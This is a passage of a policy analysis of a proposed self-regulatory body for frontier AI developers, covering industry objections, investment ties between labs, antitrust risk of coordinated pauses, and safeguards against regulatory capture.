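Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies writing them. Gomez has a commercial interest in this argument. Fortune (2026) reports that Cohere agreed to buy Germany's Aleph Alpha, creating a company worth around $20 billion, and that Gomez wants democratic countries to depend less on a few American and Chinese firms. But his complaint fits Thomas's design well, because if Cohere trained a model large enough to be covered, it would have to obey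 the rules in the United States without a vote, like other foreign developers.

David Sacks, an influential adviser to President Trump, also warned of an AI cartel and urged each company to act on its own, even if that meant slowing down, according to Le360. His advice would avoid an unlawful agreement but wouldn't help a cautious company whose competitors didn't slow down.

Mark Zuckerberg raised concerns about a national AI regulator in a call with Trump in mid-August, according to a Politico report summarized in The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*. The White House was then considering an industry-funded body like FINRA and a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's. Meta would probably belong to any compulsory body, so Zuckerberg's opposition suggests that not all large companies see such a body as a way to lock out competitors.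 House Speaker Mike Johnson also saw no consensus among the companies on standards, according to Scripps News. But this disagreement doesn't protect smaller companies if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic write the first standards without Meta.

In a broader objection on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations asked Senate leaders to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards, to require independent audits, and to let states add stronger rules. Their request would allow private auditors, and it would allow Thomas's SRO if the agency decided for itself what was safe enough, but not if the agency merely approved whatever the members sent it. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends a similar compromise for international standards, in which governments accept the companies' offer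 to help but include civil society and make the results enforceable.

### Competitors that own one another

Thomas warns that investments between developers could create voting blocs. The companies have announced large ones, along with contracts for computing power:

| Investor or supplier | Developer | Announced ties |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | A stake of about 27 percent and a $250 billion cloud contract (October 2025) |
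| Google | Anthropic | A stake of about 14 percent without voting rights (early 2025) and access to up to a million AI chips (October 2025) |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $8 billion of investment by November 2024; main cloud supplier |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion of investment and a $30 billion cloud contract (November 2025) |
| Amazon | OpenAI | A $38 billion cloud contract (November 2025) |

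Microsoft has money in two competing laboratories, and Google supplies one of its main competitors. These ties matter more than the exact percentages, which later funding rounds have probably changed.

A stake doesn't necessarily give the investor control. Google can't tell Anthropic how to vote, and it still has reasons to want Anthropic inspected. Suppose a suspension cost Anthropic's owners $100 million. With a 14 percent stake, Google would lose $14 million, plus any profit it would have made selling Anthropic computing power. It would still gain overall if it earned more than that from customers who switched to it. The larger the stake and the cloud contract, the less an investor gains when a competitor is punished.

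Congress could require members to disclose these ties and keep their representatives out of cases that involve a partner. Treating linked companies as a single voter would be simpler, but Microsoft's investments could then force OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete fiercely, to share one vote.

### When do rivals want enforcement?

Thomas expects members to want each other scrutinized. Every rule burdens some developers more than others, so some company gains when the body enforces it. A laboratory with excellent security, for example, would welcome inspections of one with poor security.

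He is probably right about rules with uneven costs. But companies that deal with one another for years can also reach an unspoken agreement not to report each other's violations. Suppose slow enforcement saves each member $10 million a month, and reporting a competitor's violation would bring the informer $50 million of new business. If the report ended the agreement, the lost savings would offset the informer's gain after five months. If delaying the competitor's model were worth $1 billion, offsetting the gain would take more than eight years, and the agreement would be unlikely to hold.

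Members are most likely to go easy on one another when a rule burdens them all about equally, when outsiders can't see violations, and when no single violation would decide who wins the market. A requirement to test every model for an extra month could meet all three conditions. The Nasdaq dealers, who far outnumbered the frontier laboratories, kept their spreads wide even though each could have won customers by narrowing them.

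Members would have less reason to be lenient with companies outside the body than with one another. A new open-weight competitor can't return a favor, and delaying its model helps every member that sells access to a closed one. A body might look strict because it punished outsiders while its members ignored one another's violations. The agency should therefore inspect some matters that no member has complained about.

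### When cooperation becomes a cartel

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, a test called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into this category because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

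| What the laboratories do | Antitrust risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Share attack methods, incident reports and defenses | Low | Technical information need not reveal prices or business plans |
| Develop tests and standards together | Usually low, but higher if the standards shut out competitors | Courts can weigh the benefits against the harms |
| Each decide independently to delay a model | Low | There is no agreement |
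| Each hire the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Uncertain | One company's failed test holds back another's product |
| Agree to pause together | High | A court may see an agreement to limit output |
| Stop because a statute requires it | Very low | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

To make a pause work, companies would want a written commitment, a way to verify that competitors had stopped, and a penalty for cheating, but all of these would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a joint promise to slow development with joint investment in safety research by companies that still set their own timetables. A court would view the second much more favorably.

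Good motives may not protect the laboratories from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the Court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies could reply that a catastrophe would harm people who never bought their products, but few would want to test that argument when a losing defendant pays three times the damages.

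The laboratories don't need an antitrust exemption to share most safety information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by exchanging technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, has offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. The department can also review a planned collaboration and say whether it expects to sue.

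Officials from both parties have opposed an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", and his predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing law was sufficient. Most of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One said industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards.

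In 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors and did not replace them. ITIF asked for new ones with clear safe harbors in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). New guidelines would help but wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes a private suit filed on 18 September that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) of agreeing to slow development. Several executives had endorsed versions of Amodei's proposal within hours, but public support for the same idea doesn't by itself prove an agreement.

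Sources disagree about how broad an antitrust exemption the companies want. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as narrow. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". That goes too far, because a joint pause would carry real legal risk whatever the companies' motives.

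Securities regulation suggests a sensible limit on antitrust exemptions for AI developers. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange could be liable under antitrust law for making its members cut their telephone lines to a Texas dealer without giving him a hearing. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's order. In 1975 the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions from an antitrust suit because the SEC supervised them. Congress could likewise protect AI developers only when they follow a rule or pause that the supervising agency has approved after examining its effect on competitors. Private deals between chief executives would get no protection. The exemption could also expire after a few years, so that companies would have to show Congress what it had achieved.

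### Do the proposed safeguards work?

A majority of independent governors would make it harder for the companies to control the board, but Thomas's requirement that both groups support each candidate gives the industry a veto. On a board of seven independents and five industry governors, three industry votes could block every nominee. If three independents left without being replaced, the industry governors would outnumber the independents five to four. Congress could keep departing independents on the board until their successors take office, and let the independents choose alone after the industry has rejected two candidates.

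Electing the industry seats prevents each company from having its own permanent representative, but the voting method matters just as much. If six companies filled five seats by separate majority votes, an alliance of four could win them all. Under proportional voting, the alliance would win about three. Congress could also reserve one seat for smaller developers, as FINRA does for small brokers, and another for developers that publish open-weight models.

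Thomas's levy on companies that sell computing power would stop a developer from threatening to withhold its dues. But several of the largest sellers, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also develop AI or invest in laboratories, so the payers wouldn't be neutral. The levy would also need to cover computing power that companies use themselves, or Google and Meta could train models in their own data centers without contributing. A charge of 0.1 percent on $700 billion of spending would raise $700 million, about 40 percent of FINRA's net revenue. Thomas would have Congress fix a minimum and maximum rate so that neither the members nor the agency could underfund the body.

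Public comment would give Gomez and other outsiders a chance to object before a rule took effect. Thomas specifically requires it when the agency requests a rule, but it is at least as important when the members propose one themselves. The large companies would still submit the longest and most technical comments. To help other comments influence the rules, the body should have to explain how each rule affects small and open-weight developers, and the agency should check that explanation.

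Limits on moving between the body and the industry are harder to design because the body needs people who have built frontier models. Thomas expects the body to pay engineers about $1 million a year and to borrow others from member companies for the committees that draft rules. A borrowed engineer who will soon return to OpenAI has a reason to protect OpenAI's plans. The body could let borrowed staff give advice but keep them away from rules that affect a model their employer is about to release. Permanent staff could agree to a paid break of perhaps a year before joining a company they had examined. Staff and independent governors should also sell their shares in AI companies before they start, since a former employee's stock may be worth more than any future job.

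All these measures make capture harder, but none helps much if the whole board decides to do nothing. The supervising agency's power to act without the SRO is the most important safeguard against mutual leniency, because it doesn't depend on any member being willing to act against another.

The agency may also do nothing, especially if a chief executive can call the president to complain. Congress could let any developer, employee or public-interest group petition the agency to act on a specific danger, and require a written answer within 60 days. If the agency refused without a good reason, the petitioner could ask a court to make it reconsider.
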